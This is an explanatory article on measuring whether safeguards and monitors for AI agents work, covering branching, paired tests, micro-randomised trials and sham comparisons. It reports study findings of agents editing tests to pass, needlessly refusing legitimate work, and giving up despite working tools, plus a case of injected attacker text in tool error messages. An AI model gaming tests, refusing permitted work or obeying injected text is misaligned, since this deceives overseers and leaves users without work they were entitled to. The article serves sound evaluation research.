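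With one of the two robot models, 66 attempts at the main set of tasks failed. In just 14 of them, the researchers found a point from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success. When the manoeuvre was also an option, they found such a point in 34. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm would have been unlikely to save the attempt with either response. In some other set-ups, the manoeuvre made recovery less likely.

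The researchers also considered stopping the robot and starting over, which saves time on a doomed attempt but wastes it on a good one. They calculated the effect on total time from ordinary logs instead of running branches. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for a while, caught 88% of failures. But 86% of attempts would have succeeded without intervention, and to save time overall the monitor could interrupt no more than about 1% of those; it interrupted 7.25%. Across 15 comparisons of monitors and test sets, none showed a monitor beating never intervening, although the same monitors passed 61 of 75 standard tests of accuracy and timing.

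Monitors did better when failures were more common. In one set-up where about a third of attempts failed, a monitor slightly reduced the cost per completed task. All the failures in this study were simulated robots running out of time, so the exact figures won't apply to agents that use software.

### How many pairs does it take?

Branching produces paired data, and McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether a paired difference could be due to chance. It ignores the pairs that end the same way. If a safeguard has no effect, the remaining pairs are equally likely to be rescues or disruptions, like the two sides of a coin. With b rescues and c disruptions, the test statistic is

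z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

For the refresh with an out-of-date view, b is 17 and c is 10, so z is about 1.35. An exact coin-flip calculation, which is better for small numbers, gives a p-value of 0.25, so the split could easily be due to chance.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but the selective policy's 300 episodes came from only 75 tasks. Its 11 rescues and 2 disruptions would give a p-value of about 0.02 under that assumption. Xiao and colleagues instead used a sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the gain or loss of whole tasks and counts how often the result is at least as good as the policy's. This gave a p-value of 0.034.

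Pairing can greatly reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. Suppose that a safeguard raises the success rate from 55% to 60%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The approximate sample size is

n = 7.85 × V/0.05²,

where 0.05 is the difference to detect and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. V measures the random variation in the comparison.

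For two independent groups, V is 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.4875. The evaluator needs about 1,530 runs per group, or 3,060 in all.

For pairs, V depends on the share of rescues, r, and the share of disruptions, d:

V = r + d − (r − d)².

If the safeguard rescues 8% of runs and disrupts 3%, V is 0.1075, and about 340 pairs are enough. That is 680 continuations instead of 3,060 runs, and each continuation starts partway through the task.

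The saving depends on most pairs ending the same way. If the two endings were unrelated, 27% of pairs would look like rescues and 22% like disruptions. V would be 0.4875 again, and the evaluator would need 1,530 pairs. Xiao and colleagues' refresh changed so many endings that they would have needed about 450 tasks, more than four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

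Saving many states from a few long runs doesn't solve this problem, because pairs from the same task are no more independent than Wink's repeated checks of one run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sketch a design with 288 saved states from 144 tasks and three continuations per condition. They estimate that it could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 10 points or more.

### Separate runs of the same task

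An evaluator can also pair runs by task without copying anything. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, tested 15 written rules for coding agents that they derived from 461 records of past failures. One rule forbids weakening a failing test to make it pass. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, looks up the relevant rules before it acts on each instruction. Dai and Wang gave it 100 tasks that they did not use to write the rules. It attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without them, starting fresh each time.

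| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% | −51.7 to −33.0 points |
| Legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% | −17.0 to +3.0 points |
| Needless refusal | 0% | 19.3% | +12.7 to +26.7 points |
| Fully successful run | 21.7% | 35.0% | +5.3 to +21.7 points |

A fully successful run completes all the legitimate work without any abnormal behaviour. Each task contained a step designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

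All the tasks came from a collection of documented failures, yet the agent behaved normally in 31% of its new runs without the rules. Comparing runs that used the rules with the old failures would therefore have overstated the rules' effect, because some of those runs would have gone normally anyway.

On 41 tasks the agent behaved abnormally only without the rules, and on 3 only with them. Chance can't plausibly explain such an uneven split. But the runs being compared shared no steps, so some of the 41 differences may be due to chance, and nobody can tell which. Three reviewers tried to judge how the rules affected each of the 300 runs that had them, and decided that the rules had improved safety in 129 and worsened it in 7. The net gain of 122 is close to the measured drop of 127 abnormal runs, so their judgments look reasonable on average. However, no run had an exact match without the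 rules to check the judgments against, and the reviewers could see which runs had the rules.

In *EpiSEM-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compared separate runs. They hid facts that an agent needed to act safely, then ran the same tasks with the same facts missing, with and without a tool that could retrieve them. Access to the tool reduced unsafe actions for all ten models, though some tasks went worse with it. The tool could have caused those worse results, or they could be variation between runs.

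Rules like Dai and Wang's influence the agent from the start, so there is no single moment at which to branch, and separate runs are the natural choice. Comparing separate runs captures everything the rules change, including which problems the agent runs into. Branching at an alert measures only the effect of one intervention on a run that has already reached that point, which is more useful for deciding whether a particular alert is worth acting on.

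### Which step caused the failure?

Developers can also use branching to search a failed run for the step that went wrong. Reading the log is often not enough. On one benchmark, the best models agreed with human annotators about which step was to blame in only about 14% of cases, according to Shah. The annotators may be wrong too. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reexamined 29 of the benchmark's cases and found the annotators' answer doubtful in 14. Some runs contained several failed plans, each with its own mistake, so there was no single step to blame.

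Shah's method is to go back to a step, let the same model choose again, and run the task forward many times. If the failure rate drops, the choice at that step mattered. But choosing again at one step also changes everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear to have caused the failure.

Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides to give a refund it shouldn't, and then issues the refund. The agent makes that bad decision half the time, and always issues the refund once it has decided to. If the evaluator restarts from the lookup, half the runs end well, but only because the agent makes the decision again. Restarting from the decision also saves half the runs, while restarting from the refund saves none. Shah therefore blames the last step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, which here is the decision.

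This rule can't divide the blame when two mistakes cause a failure together. Shah handles these cases with the *Shapley value*, a game-theory method for sharing out a joint result. A step's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the failure rate, averaged over every order in which the steps could be added.

In one of Shah's artificial tests, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each does so 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. The failure rate is 100% with both original mistakes in place and 9% when the agent redoes both steps, so the mistakes together account for 91 percentage points, or 45.5 each. The method's estimates were 44 and 45, with almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. If the evaluator instead redoes one step and leaves the other mistake in place, the failure rate falls to 30%. Each step then appears to account for 70 points, for a total of 140 instead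 of 91.

Shah tested the method only on artificial examples with known answers, so it is unclear how well it works on real agents. The method also needs tools that the evaluator can safely run many times.

Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, tries to repair the suspected step instead of letting the agent choose again. It works on teams of agents led by an orchestrator, which plans the task and instructs the others. A language model divides a failed run into separate plans, guesses where each went wrong, and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point. DoVer then restores the run to just before the edit and continues it from there three times. In one case, an agent had been scrolling aimlessly through an archive of astronomy pictures. DoVer told it to search for particular words within the right dates, and the team found the answer.

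The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on two sets of difficult research tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on maths problems. On the research tasks, between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't or couldn't carry out the new instruction.

Ma and colleagues compared these successes only with the original failures, so it is unclear how many the edits caused. On the maths problems, the agents failed just 214 of 2,400 at the first attempt, and many of those failures may have been due to chance and fixable by trying again. The model that wrote the edits also saw the correct answer, so some edits may have worked as hints even if the step they replaced was harmless. The researchers also tested two methods that criticise a finished run, and neither fixed any of 26 failures. But those methods act at the end, so the results don't show how often a run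 would have succeeded if it had been continued from the middle without an edit.

*CausalFlow* (2026) makes this problem worse by using a looser test, which counts a step as a cause of failure if any one of several proposed corrections leads to success. If an unedited continuation would succeed 20% of the time, five useless corrections have a 67% chance of producing at least one success, and a harmless step would then be counted as a cause. Continuing the run from the same point the same number of times without any correction would reveal the error.

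## What does randomising each intervention within a run add?

A safeguard may act many times in one run, and each intervention changes what comes after it. If a reviewer corrects an order number early on, the agent may make fewer mistakes later and leave the reviewer less to do, or it may start a longer search with more tool calls to review. Randomising once, at the start of a run or at its first alert, measures the safeguard's effect from that point on, but not which later interventions were worth making. Comparing later steps with and without an intervention can mislead, because earlier interventions affect which runs get that far and what state they are in. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the same difficulty in deciding, for example, whether an AI system should call another tool.

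One solution is to randomise every intervention separately, which researchers who design health apps have done for about a decade.

### Suggestions to go for a walk

*Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design with HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive people to walk. Five times a day, the app randomises whether to send a suggestion suited to the time, place and weather. Each person is therefore randomised 210 times over six weeks. The researchers set the probability of sending a suggestion at 40%, or about two a day, to avoid overburdening people.

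An ordinary trial would give the app to half the participants and show whether it works overall. It wouldn't show when a suggestion helps, because the suggestions wouldn't be timed at random. A micro-randomised trial also compares each person with themselves at other times, so it needs far fewer participants.

Klasnja and colleagues mainly wanted to measure short-term effects, such as the number of steps in the hour after a suggestion. People who evaluate safeguards usually care more about how the run ends. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) introduces a way to estimate how one suggestion affects an outcome at the end of the study while all the other suggestions stay random. In the HeartSteps data, early suggestions did more for people's long-term walking habits than later ones.

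Some moments are ineligible for randomisation. For example, an app shouldn't send a suggestion to somebody who is driving. Similarly, a developer may want a person to approve every deletion of customer records. A micro-randomised trial can then measure the effect of other reviews, but not of those approvals.

### One review, three effects

In November 2026, Sawarni and colleagues at Stanford published a version of this design for agents. Each time the agent reaches an eligible decision, such as a proposed tool call, the software records the proposal and everything that led up to it. It then randomly selects whether to intervene, and the agent carries on. The evaluator doesn't need access to the model's internals.

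Let Hₜ be the recorded history up to decision t, including the agent's proposal and any earlier interventions. Aₜ is 1 if the software intervenes and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is the outcome of the run. A policy π is a rule that determines when to intervene, given the history. The policy that decides at random is g, and the policy that never intervenes is π₀. Finally, Yₜ(a; π) is the outcome if the software sets Aₜ to a and follows π from then on. The effect of intervening at a decision with history h is

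b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h].

Statisticians call this a *blip* because the intervention changes at only one moment. Its size depends on what happens afterwards, and the researchers estimate three quantities:

- **The effect when later interventions stay random** is b(h; g), averaged over a group of decisions, such as all proposed cancellations.
- **The effect when no interventions follow** is b(h; π₀), averaged over the same decisions.
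- **The policy gain** is V(π) − V(π₀), where V(π) is the average outcome when π governs the whole run.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. An agent looks up a customer's order and then cancels it. In 40% of runs, it looks up the wrong order and cancels it unless a reviewer stops it. A reviewer who checks either call always catches the mistake, and reviews never do any harm. Without reviews, 60% of runs succeed.

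Suppose the software reviews each call with probability 1/2. If it reviews the lookup, every run succeeds. If it doesn't, the cancellation review still catches half the mistakes, so 80% of runs succeed. The lookup review therefore adds 20 points. Reviewing the cancellation adds 40 points if the software didn't review the lookup and nothing if it did, which also averages 20.

| | Review of the lookup | Review of the cancellation | Average |
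|---|---|---|---|
| Later reviews stay random | +20 points | +20 points | +20 points |
| No later reviews | +40 points | +20 points | +30 points |

Reviewing both calls raises the success rate from 60% to 100%, a gain of 40 points. Reviewing only the cancellation would achieve the same gain with half the work. A developer who saw only the 20-point average for the cancellation review would underestimate its gain when used alone, because in half the experiment's runs somebody had already checked the lookup.

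When later reviews are left random, the effect also depends on how often the software intervenes. If it reviewed 90% of calls, the lookup review would add only 4 points, because a later review would catch nearly every mistake anyway. Qian shows that trials of the same health app can also disagree just because they send suggestions with different probabilities. An evaluator should report the probability alongside the effect.

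### Scoring each decision

To estimate the effect with later interventions left random, Sawarni and colleagues use *augmented inverse probability weighting*. A statistical model first predicts the outcome from the history at each decision, once assuming an intervention (m₁) and once assuming none (m₀). If e is the probability of intervening, the decision's score is

D = m₁ − m₀ + (A/e)(Y − m₁) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m₀).

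The first part of the score, m₁ − m₀, is the predicted effect, and the rest corrects it using the actual outcome. Only one correction applies to each decision because A is either 1 or 0, and with e = 1/2 the prediction error is multiplied by 2. The estimated effect is the average score.

Here are six invented decisions from six separate runs:

| Reviewed? | m₁ | m₀ | Outcome Y | Score D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
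| Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 + 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.3 |
| Yes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 + 2(1 − 0.7) = 0.9 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 + 2(0 − 0.5) = −0.8 |
| No | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 − 2(1 − 0.8) = −0.3 |
| No | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 − 2(0 − 0.4) = 1.0 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 − 2(0 − 0.2) = 0.7 |

The scores add up to 1.8, so the estimated effect is 0.30, or 30 percentage points. Without predictions (setting m₁ and m₀ to 0), the estimate would be 33 points, the difference between two successes in three and one in three. The scores would range from −2 to 2 instead of −0.8 to 1.0. Good predictions reduce this spread, which makes the estimate more precise.

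Bad predictions don't bias the estimate. Suppose the model predicts that 90% of reviewed decisions of a certain kind will end in success, but only 70% do. The formula doubles this average shortfall of 20 points but applies it to only half the decisions, so it lowers the average score by 20 points, which cancels the error. This works because the evaluator knows the probability of intervening, but it also requires the model to have learned its predictions from other runs. The researchers therefore divide the runs into five groups and predict the outcomes in each group with a model trained on the other four.

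Like Wink's repeated checks, decisions from the same run aren't independent, so the researchers add up the scores within each run before calculating the margin of error.

### When few runs follow the policy

Randomisation guarantees that each eligible decision could have gone either way and that, given the recorded history, the decision to intervene is unrelated to how the run would otherwise have gone. It doesn't prevent spillover between runs. If there is no spillover, the evaluator can estimate the effect of intervening at one point, while later interventions remain random, without modelling the agent's behaviour.

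In principle, an evaluator could also use the same data to estimate the effect of an intervention when no others follow it, or the gain from a policy, but few runs happen to follow the policy in question. If a run has ten eligible decisions, the software will leave all ten alone in only 1 run out of 1,024, or about twice in a trial of 2,280 such runs. The evaluator could give each of those runs a weight of 1,024, but then the estimate would depend almost entirely on two runs.

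The variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) explains. A common remedy is to weight the reward at each step only by the decisions made up to that step. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that this doesn't always reduce the variance. This weighting makes no difference if the only reward comes at the end of the run.

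Sawarni and colleagues instead use *structural nested mean models*, which estimate the effects of later interventions and subtract them from the outcome. *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (Vansteelandt and Joffe, 2014) describes this as peeling off the effects of treatment. In the order example, the analyst starts with the cancellation review and finds that it adds 40 points if nobody reviewed the lookup and nothing otherwise. The analyst then subtracts 40 points from each run in which somebody reviewed only the cancellation. This lowers the average success rate without a lookup review from 80% to 60%, while the rate with one stays at 100%. The difference of 40 points is the correct effect of the lookup review when no other review follows.

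This works only if the model describes the later effects correctly. If it gives every cancellation review the same effect, the estimate of that effect will be 20 points. Since half the runs have such a review, the analyst will subtract an average of 10 points from each group. The lookup review will then seem to add 90 − 70 = 20 points, half its true effect. More runs wouldn't fix this error, and the confidence interval wouldn't reflect it.

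The Stanford researchers' models add up contributions from hand-picked features, such as which tool the agent proposes, whether an earlier call failed, and whether an earlier review changed a proposal. For health apps with hundreds of decisions per person, Qian argues that such models need either unrealistic assumptions or more parameters than researchers can reliably estimate. Most agent runs have fewer decisions than that, but the problem gets worse as runs get longer.

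With the effects in hand, the researchers can estimate the value of a policy that the experiment never followed, using a formula from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (2020):

V(π) = E[Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) b(Hₜ; π)].

Here π(Hₜ) is 1 if the policy would intervene at decision t and 0 if it wouldn't. The formula starts with the actual outcome, adds the effect of each intervention the policy would have made but the experiment didn't, and subtracts the effect of each intervention the experiment made but the policy wouldn't have.

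In the order example, 90% of the randomised runs succeed. To find the success rate without any reviews, the analyst subtracts 40 points for the lookup review in half the runs (20 points overall) and 40 points for the cancellation review in the quarter of runs that had only that review (10 points overall). This gives 90 − 20 − 10 = 60%, which is correct.

### Reviewing a shop assistant's tool calls

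Sawarni and colleagues first tried the method on the retail tasks of τ-bench. Two agents each attempted 114 original tasks and 114 variants ten times, for 2,280 runs per agent. One agent ran on GPT-5 nano and the other on Claude Haiku 5.5, both with little reasoning. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, reasoned at length. It could approve a proposed call, replace it, or suggest a question for the customer, but it couldn't look anything up in the database.

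For GPT-5 nano, reviews improved task success on average for calls that read from the database and for calls that changed it. The 95% intervals for the effect were above zero for cancelling orders and changing the items in them, but included zero for changing the payment. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had almost no effect on average, though the interval for looking up account details was above zero.

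The researchers also estimated the gain from nine policies, each of which reviews only one kind of call. To check these estimates, they ran each policy 456 times. The gains were positive for all nine policies under both methods, and the two intervals overlapped each time. For eight of the nine, the gain in the direct runs fell within the model's interval.

That is encouraging, because a badly wrong model could easily have failed this test. But the test can't rule out errors of several points. If about half the runs succeed and the researchers ran the agent equally often without reviews, each direct estimate has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The test also covered only one agent on one benchmark.

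The direct test needed 4,104 runs for the nine policies, not counting the runs without reviews, while the randomised trial needed 2,280. The difference grows with every further policy, because the evaluator can reuse the randomised runs.

### A useful review, or a lucky one?

The researchers collected 3,096 runs per agent in ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which agents operate a simulated phone and can earn partial credit. They estimated the effects of review for 49 overlapping groups of decisions, from broad capabilities to single tools.

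For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls to time and calculation tools raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that group, which converts a date and time into a timestamp, the gain was 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). A developer who looked only at the result for the whole group might miss that a reviewer is useful for this tool.

The result could also be luck. Even if reviews did nothing, we would expect about 2.5 of 49 such intervals to exclude zero. The interval for the timestamp tool corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, would require a p-value below about 0.001. That correction is too strict for overlapping groups, but the evidence for this tool is still weak. Sawarni and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they recommend testing promising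 tools in separate trials with comparisons chosen in advance.

They also chose the structure of their ToolSandbox model after looking at diagnostics from the data, and the intervals don't account for that choice. This affects the estimates of policy gains and of effects without later reviews. It doesn't affect the two results above, which come from trials of single reviews where later reviews were left random.

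### Bad advice after a failed attempt

The same design can measure the effect of harmful inputs. On ImpossibleBench, a coding agent running on Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts to pass a set of tests, some of which contradicted each other. It could also stop and report the contradiction. After each of the first five failures, the software randomly added either a neutral note or one encouraging the agent to break the rules, usually by editing the tests. The agent's instructions forbade this and warned that notes couldn't override them. The analysis covered 1,218 runs, and the outcome was whether the agent broke the rules.

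| When the agent received the note | Increase in rule-breaking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 points | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure | 9.4 points | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half the tests passing | 0.3 points | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of the tests passing, but not all | 5.7 points | 2.3 to 9.2 |

These results suggest that a safeguard against bad advice matters most late in a run and when the agent's code is nearly finished. The evidence about timing is weaker. If the estimates are independent, the difference between the fifth failure and the first is 6.1 points, with an interval from about −1 to 13. For nearly finished code, the corresponding difference is 5.4 points, with an interval from about 1 to 9.

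Timing may not be the cause. Only runs that have failed five times without a detected violation or a report reach the last note, and those runs may involve harder tasks. An agent that gets a neutral note after its first failure may also receive harmful notes later, which makes the early note look less important. The last note doesn't have this problem because no notes follow it.

An intervention can affect agents even when a policy that uses it has no effect. For example, one policy in this experiment sends a harmful note only to agents that have already received one. Since it never sends a first note, it never sends any, and its effect is zero however strongly agents respond to a repeated note.

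### Choosing between randomisation and branching

For a single type of decision, branching is usually more precise than randomising within a run, because the two copies share a task and a history. The evaluator can also switch off all later reviews in both copies to measure the effect without later interventions, and this needs no structural model.

Testing from saved states requires another saved state and more continuations for each additional moment the evaluator wants to test. A micro-randomised trial instead runs each task forward as usual and collects data at every eligible decision. It needs only the random choices, the outcome and the history that the software recorded.

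Randomising each intervention within a run is suitable for live systems, where randomisation is already practical on a large scale. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how well they work for its users, randomly chooses a model for each session with its agent service, which had 128,244 sessions in one week of 2026. One of its measures is how many more shell commands an agent needs to recover from a failed one. Because Arena randomises once per session, its results can show which model recovers faster but not whether intervening after a particular error would help. Randomising each intervention could show whether it does.

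If the developer has only one policy in mind, a simpler trial may be enough. Vasudev and colleagues estimated their rescue and disruption rates from a small pilot. These estimates correctly predicted a gain on ALFWorld, where the agent usually failed, and no gain on tasks where the agent usually succeeded. The policy added 2.8 points on ALFWorld. Randomising every intervention is more useful when the developer doesn't yet know which decisions to target.

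The agents in the Stanford trials were small, and the researchers acknowledge that the strongest models may already solve most tasks on these benchmarks. The same reviewer might help a stronger agent less, or harm it more often.

The decision points were also easy for software to recognise, since each was a proposed tool call or a failed attempt. Many monitors look for something vaguer, such as an agent that sounds too confident or contradicts itself. To randomise interventions at such moments, the evaluator first needs a detector that works while the agent is running. The trial then measures the effect of intervening at the moments the detector finds, not at those it misses.

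## Which part of the safeguard did the work?

Randomisation and branching can show that a safeguard changes how runs end, but not which part of it is responsible. Suppose a trial shows that the message "This command has failed three times. Try something else." raises the coding agent's success rate. The agent may have changed course because of the advice. But the message also interrupted a repetitive pattern and added new text to the model's context, and some safeguards also give the agent an extra turn. Any of these might be enough to help, just as Xiao and colleagues' household agent benefited from a second look even when the software hid what the look revealed.

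A developer who credits the wrong part of a safeguard may spend resources on detailed diagnoses that agents don't need, or simplify the system by removing the part that worked.

### Nothing, a sham or the full safeguard

To separate these explanations, an evaluator can randomly assign each run to receive no intervention, the full safeguard, or a sham intervention. Like a placebo, the sham imitates the safeguard but leaves out the part believed to work. For the coding agent, the sham could be the message "Continue with the task", sent after the third failure.

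Let N, S and F be the success rates with nothing, the sham and the full safeguard. Then

F − N = (S − N) + (F − S).

F − N is the safeguard's whole effect. S − N is the effect of everything the sham imitates, such as the interruption, and F − S is the effect of adding the part the sham leaves out.

Suppose 58% of runs succeed with no intervention, 76% with the sham and 82% with the full message. The full message adds 24 percentage points, but the interruption accounts for 18 of them and the advice for only 6. If the developer hadn't tested the sham, they would probably credit the advice with all 24.

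Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the 24-point difference at the usual significance level, the evaluator needs about 53 runs per group. The evaluator needs about 720 per group for the 6-point difference. Many studies are therefore large enough to detect that a safeguard works but too small to identify which part was responsible.

Medical researchers have used three-armed trials for decades. In *Spontaneous Improvement in Randomised Clinical Trials* (2009), Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche combined 37 such trials, with about 2,900 patients. Patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations without treatment, 0.44 with a placebo and 1.01 with the active treatment. They therefore attributed 24% of the improvement under active treatment to spontaneous improvement and 20% to the placebo, which leaves 56% for the treatment itself. Spontaneous improvement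 here includes regression to the mean as well as real recovery.

These shares are easy to overinterpret. The subtraction correctly shows what the treatment adds to a placebo, but that may differ from what the treatment would do alone. If a placebo and a painkiller relieve pain in the same way, the painkiller may add little to the placebo even though it would work well on its own. Testing this requires a fourth group that gets the drug without knowing it. For the coding agent, the fourth group could get the advice in its initial instructions, with no interruption later.

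### Taking Outcome Monitors apart

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested the parts of a safeguard against silent tool failures. In a silent failure, a tool returns something wrong, such as a negative price or an old error page, in the usual format, and the agent may treat it as fact. A timeout is not silent, because the agent can see that something went wrong.

The monitor learns rules from normal runs about what a tool's results should look like. For example, prices are always positive, and the flight number in the result matches the one in the request. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and attaches a message. The message states the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover, including the one that just failed, but the agent can ignore it.

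The main test used 80 difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools. Four models attempted each task with and without the monitor. The monitor raised completion from 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%), rescuing 62 runs that failed without it and disrupting 7 that succeeded without it. The 95% interval for the gain was 11 to 23 percentage points. A fifth model, tested separately, went from 5 completed tasks to 20. Agents in both groups had instructions to check whether tool results made sense, so those instructions can't explain the gain.

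This result does not show whether agents needed the diagnosis, the list of tools, the timing or just a warning. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested each on two of the models, with 57 tasks per model.

| Comparison | Tasks completed, out of 114 | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed diagnosis against a general caution, both with the tool list | 40 against 43 | −2.6 points | −11.4 to 6.1 |
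| Caution at the faulty result against the same caution at the next normal one | 33 against 32 | +0.9 points | −4.4 to 6.1 |
| Caution on every result, without the tool list, against no message | 30 against 29 | +0.9 points | −6.1 to 7.9 |
| Caution on every result, with the tool list against without it | 43 against 30 | +11.4 points | 2.6 to 20.2 |

The general caution told the agent only that the result might be unreliable and that the agent should verify it. This caution worked as well as a message specifying which field was wrong and what the monitor had expected. Without the list of tools, the caution made almost no difference, and restoring the list brought the gain back.

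The researchers discovered partly by accident that the list mattered. Their timing experiment included a group that received the caution after every tool result, and this group completed 46 of 114 tasks. They then noticed that every caution in this group also listed alternative tools. For one model, 9 of the 14 rescues began with the agent calling a tool from the list. So they ran a new experiment with and without the list, and wrote down in advance how they would interpret each possible result.

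The evidence that the list helped comes mainly from one model. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 24 tasks with the list, 16 without it and 12 with no message. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 19, 14 and 17 in the same three conditions, so it completed only two more tasks with the list than with no message. This experiment also attached a caution to every result, about 600 per model, whereas the monitor's own trigger produced 80 to 91. Removing the list from the monitor's less frequent messages might have a different effect.

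The list of alternatives may not fully explain the monitor's benefit. A cruder detector, which only checked results against the tools' published formats, raised completion from 13 of 80 tasks to 21, compared with 25 for the full monitor. Only 12% of the cruder detector's messages offered more than one way to recover, compared with 92% of the full monitor's. The cruder detector's gain could be due to chance (p = 0.057), but if it is real, a warning that offers little more than another call to the same tool can also help.

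The timing result is weaker than it looks. Agents that received no message in that experiment completed 26 tasks, so even the well-timed caution showed no clear benefit that its timing could explain. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculate that each comparison that showed no difference could reliably detect only effects of at least about 17 to 19 points.

The monitor's benefit also depends on the fault. In τ-bench's shop tasks, when the software corrupted an order's status, one model completed 6 of 50 tasks without the monitor and 20 with it. When the software made the order's totals inconsistent, the model completed 35 either way, because the monitor rescued 9 runs and disrupted 9 others. Most runs with this second fault could succeed without the monitor, so it had fewer failures to prevent and more successes to disrupt.

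On ToolMaze tasks without faults, agents completed 74 of 114 both with and without the monitor. The monitor raised false alarms in 14 runs. Five tasks were completed only with the monitor and five only without it, though some of these differences may be due to chance variation between separate runs. The interval for the net effect is −5.3 to 5.3 percentage points. If the true effects on faulty and fault-free runs were both at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, the monitor would help overall only if at least 32% of runs had a fault.

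### Safety guidance, recovery guidance and an extra turn

A safeguard can combine several parts. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents that had to file an issue and write a report on a private copy of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, while some of their tool calls were made to fail. One experiment compared three setups: no added safeguards, a safety version and a recovery version. The recovery version also made agents wait when GitLab limited their requests, and could give them another turn when they tried to stop too early.

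| Model | No added safeguards | Safety version | Recovery version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 60% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 63% | 67% |

The percentages are the share of runs with a known outcome that succeeded, with about 215 such runs per cell. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 164 of 216 runs with the recovery version and 129 with the safety version. The recovery version also offered the extra turn, so we can't tell from this comparison whether advice on recovering works better than advice on staying safe.

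The safety version has a benefit that the table leaves out. Automatic checks flagged 47 of GPT-4o mini's unprotected runs as unsafe and none of its runs with either version. No person checked those labels, and some flags for other models were mistakes. Still, a safeguard can reduce unsafe behaviour while making the agent complete fewer tasks, so an evaluator has to decide which outcome to use for the sham comparison.

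Gupta then added a neutral message that told the agent to take one more turn and allowed it to keep or revise its answer. In a follow-up with 144 runs per condition, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 44 runs without the message, 93 with it and 89 with specific advice instead. With an automatic retry and no message, it succeeded in 72. The specific advice therefore did no better than the neutral message.

After a rate limit, the retry and the neutral message each led to success in 46 of 48 runs, compared with 21 without either. When the software forged the result of a check, the neutral message led to success in 23 of 24 runs, but the retry did so in only 3 because the call had not visibly failed.

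Even the neutral message probably didn't cause all 49 rescues counted toward its gain. In 14 of them, the software never sent the message because the run had already taken a different course.

On new tasks, the advice reduced GPT-4o mini's successes from 142 of 216 runs with the neutral message to 124. All 20 disruptions followed a rate limit. The agent still had working tools, but it called none of them and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, which may have encouraged the agent to give up. For the other two models, the differences were 0 and about 1 point.

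A revised version helped GPT-4o mini, which reached the correct final state in at least 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 with a neutral message. But this version also gave the agent information available only to the surrounding software, such as whether a lost request had gone through, and that information may have mattered more than the advice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gained nothing, because they already completed every recoverable task whose outcome was known.

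*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) shows how a security warning can get undeserved credit when it is part of a bundled control. In its tests, an agent had to create exactly one invoice, support ticket or payment. The call timed out, so the agent couldn't tell whether it had gone through. In some runs, an attacker had also added text to the error message telling the agent to do something else, such as send the invoice to another address.

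One safeguard was a prompt that warned the agent to ignore such text and advised it to check the status of the original request before trying again. When the request had not gone through, GPT-6.1 Sol completed the job in only 11 of 288 runs, and all 11 were among the 48 with this prompt. The advice to check the request is a more plausible cause than the warning, although this comparison can't separate the two. Neither model in this test tried to do what the attacker wanted, even without protection, so there was no harmful action for the warning to prevent.

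### Parts that need or replace each other

A factorial design tests every combination of a safeguard's parts. With two parts, that takes four groups: neither, one, the other and both. The *interaction* is the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = both − first part only − second part only + neither.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, found a very large interaction between two parts of their system in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. One part ranks the available commands at each step with a fixed rule and shows the agent only the top 12. The other is a prompt with instructions for recovering from errors. The table shows how much each combination changed the success rate on 134 tasks.

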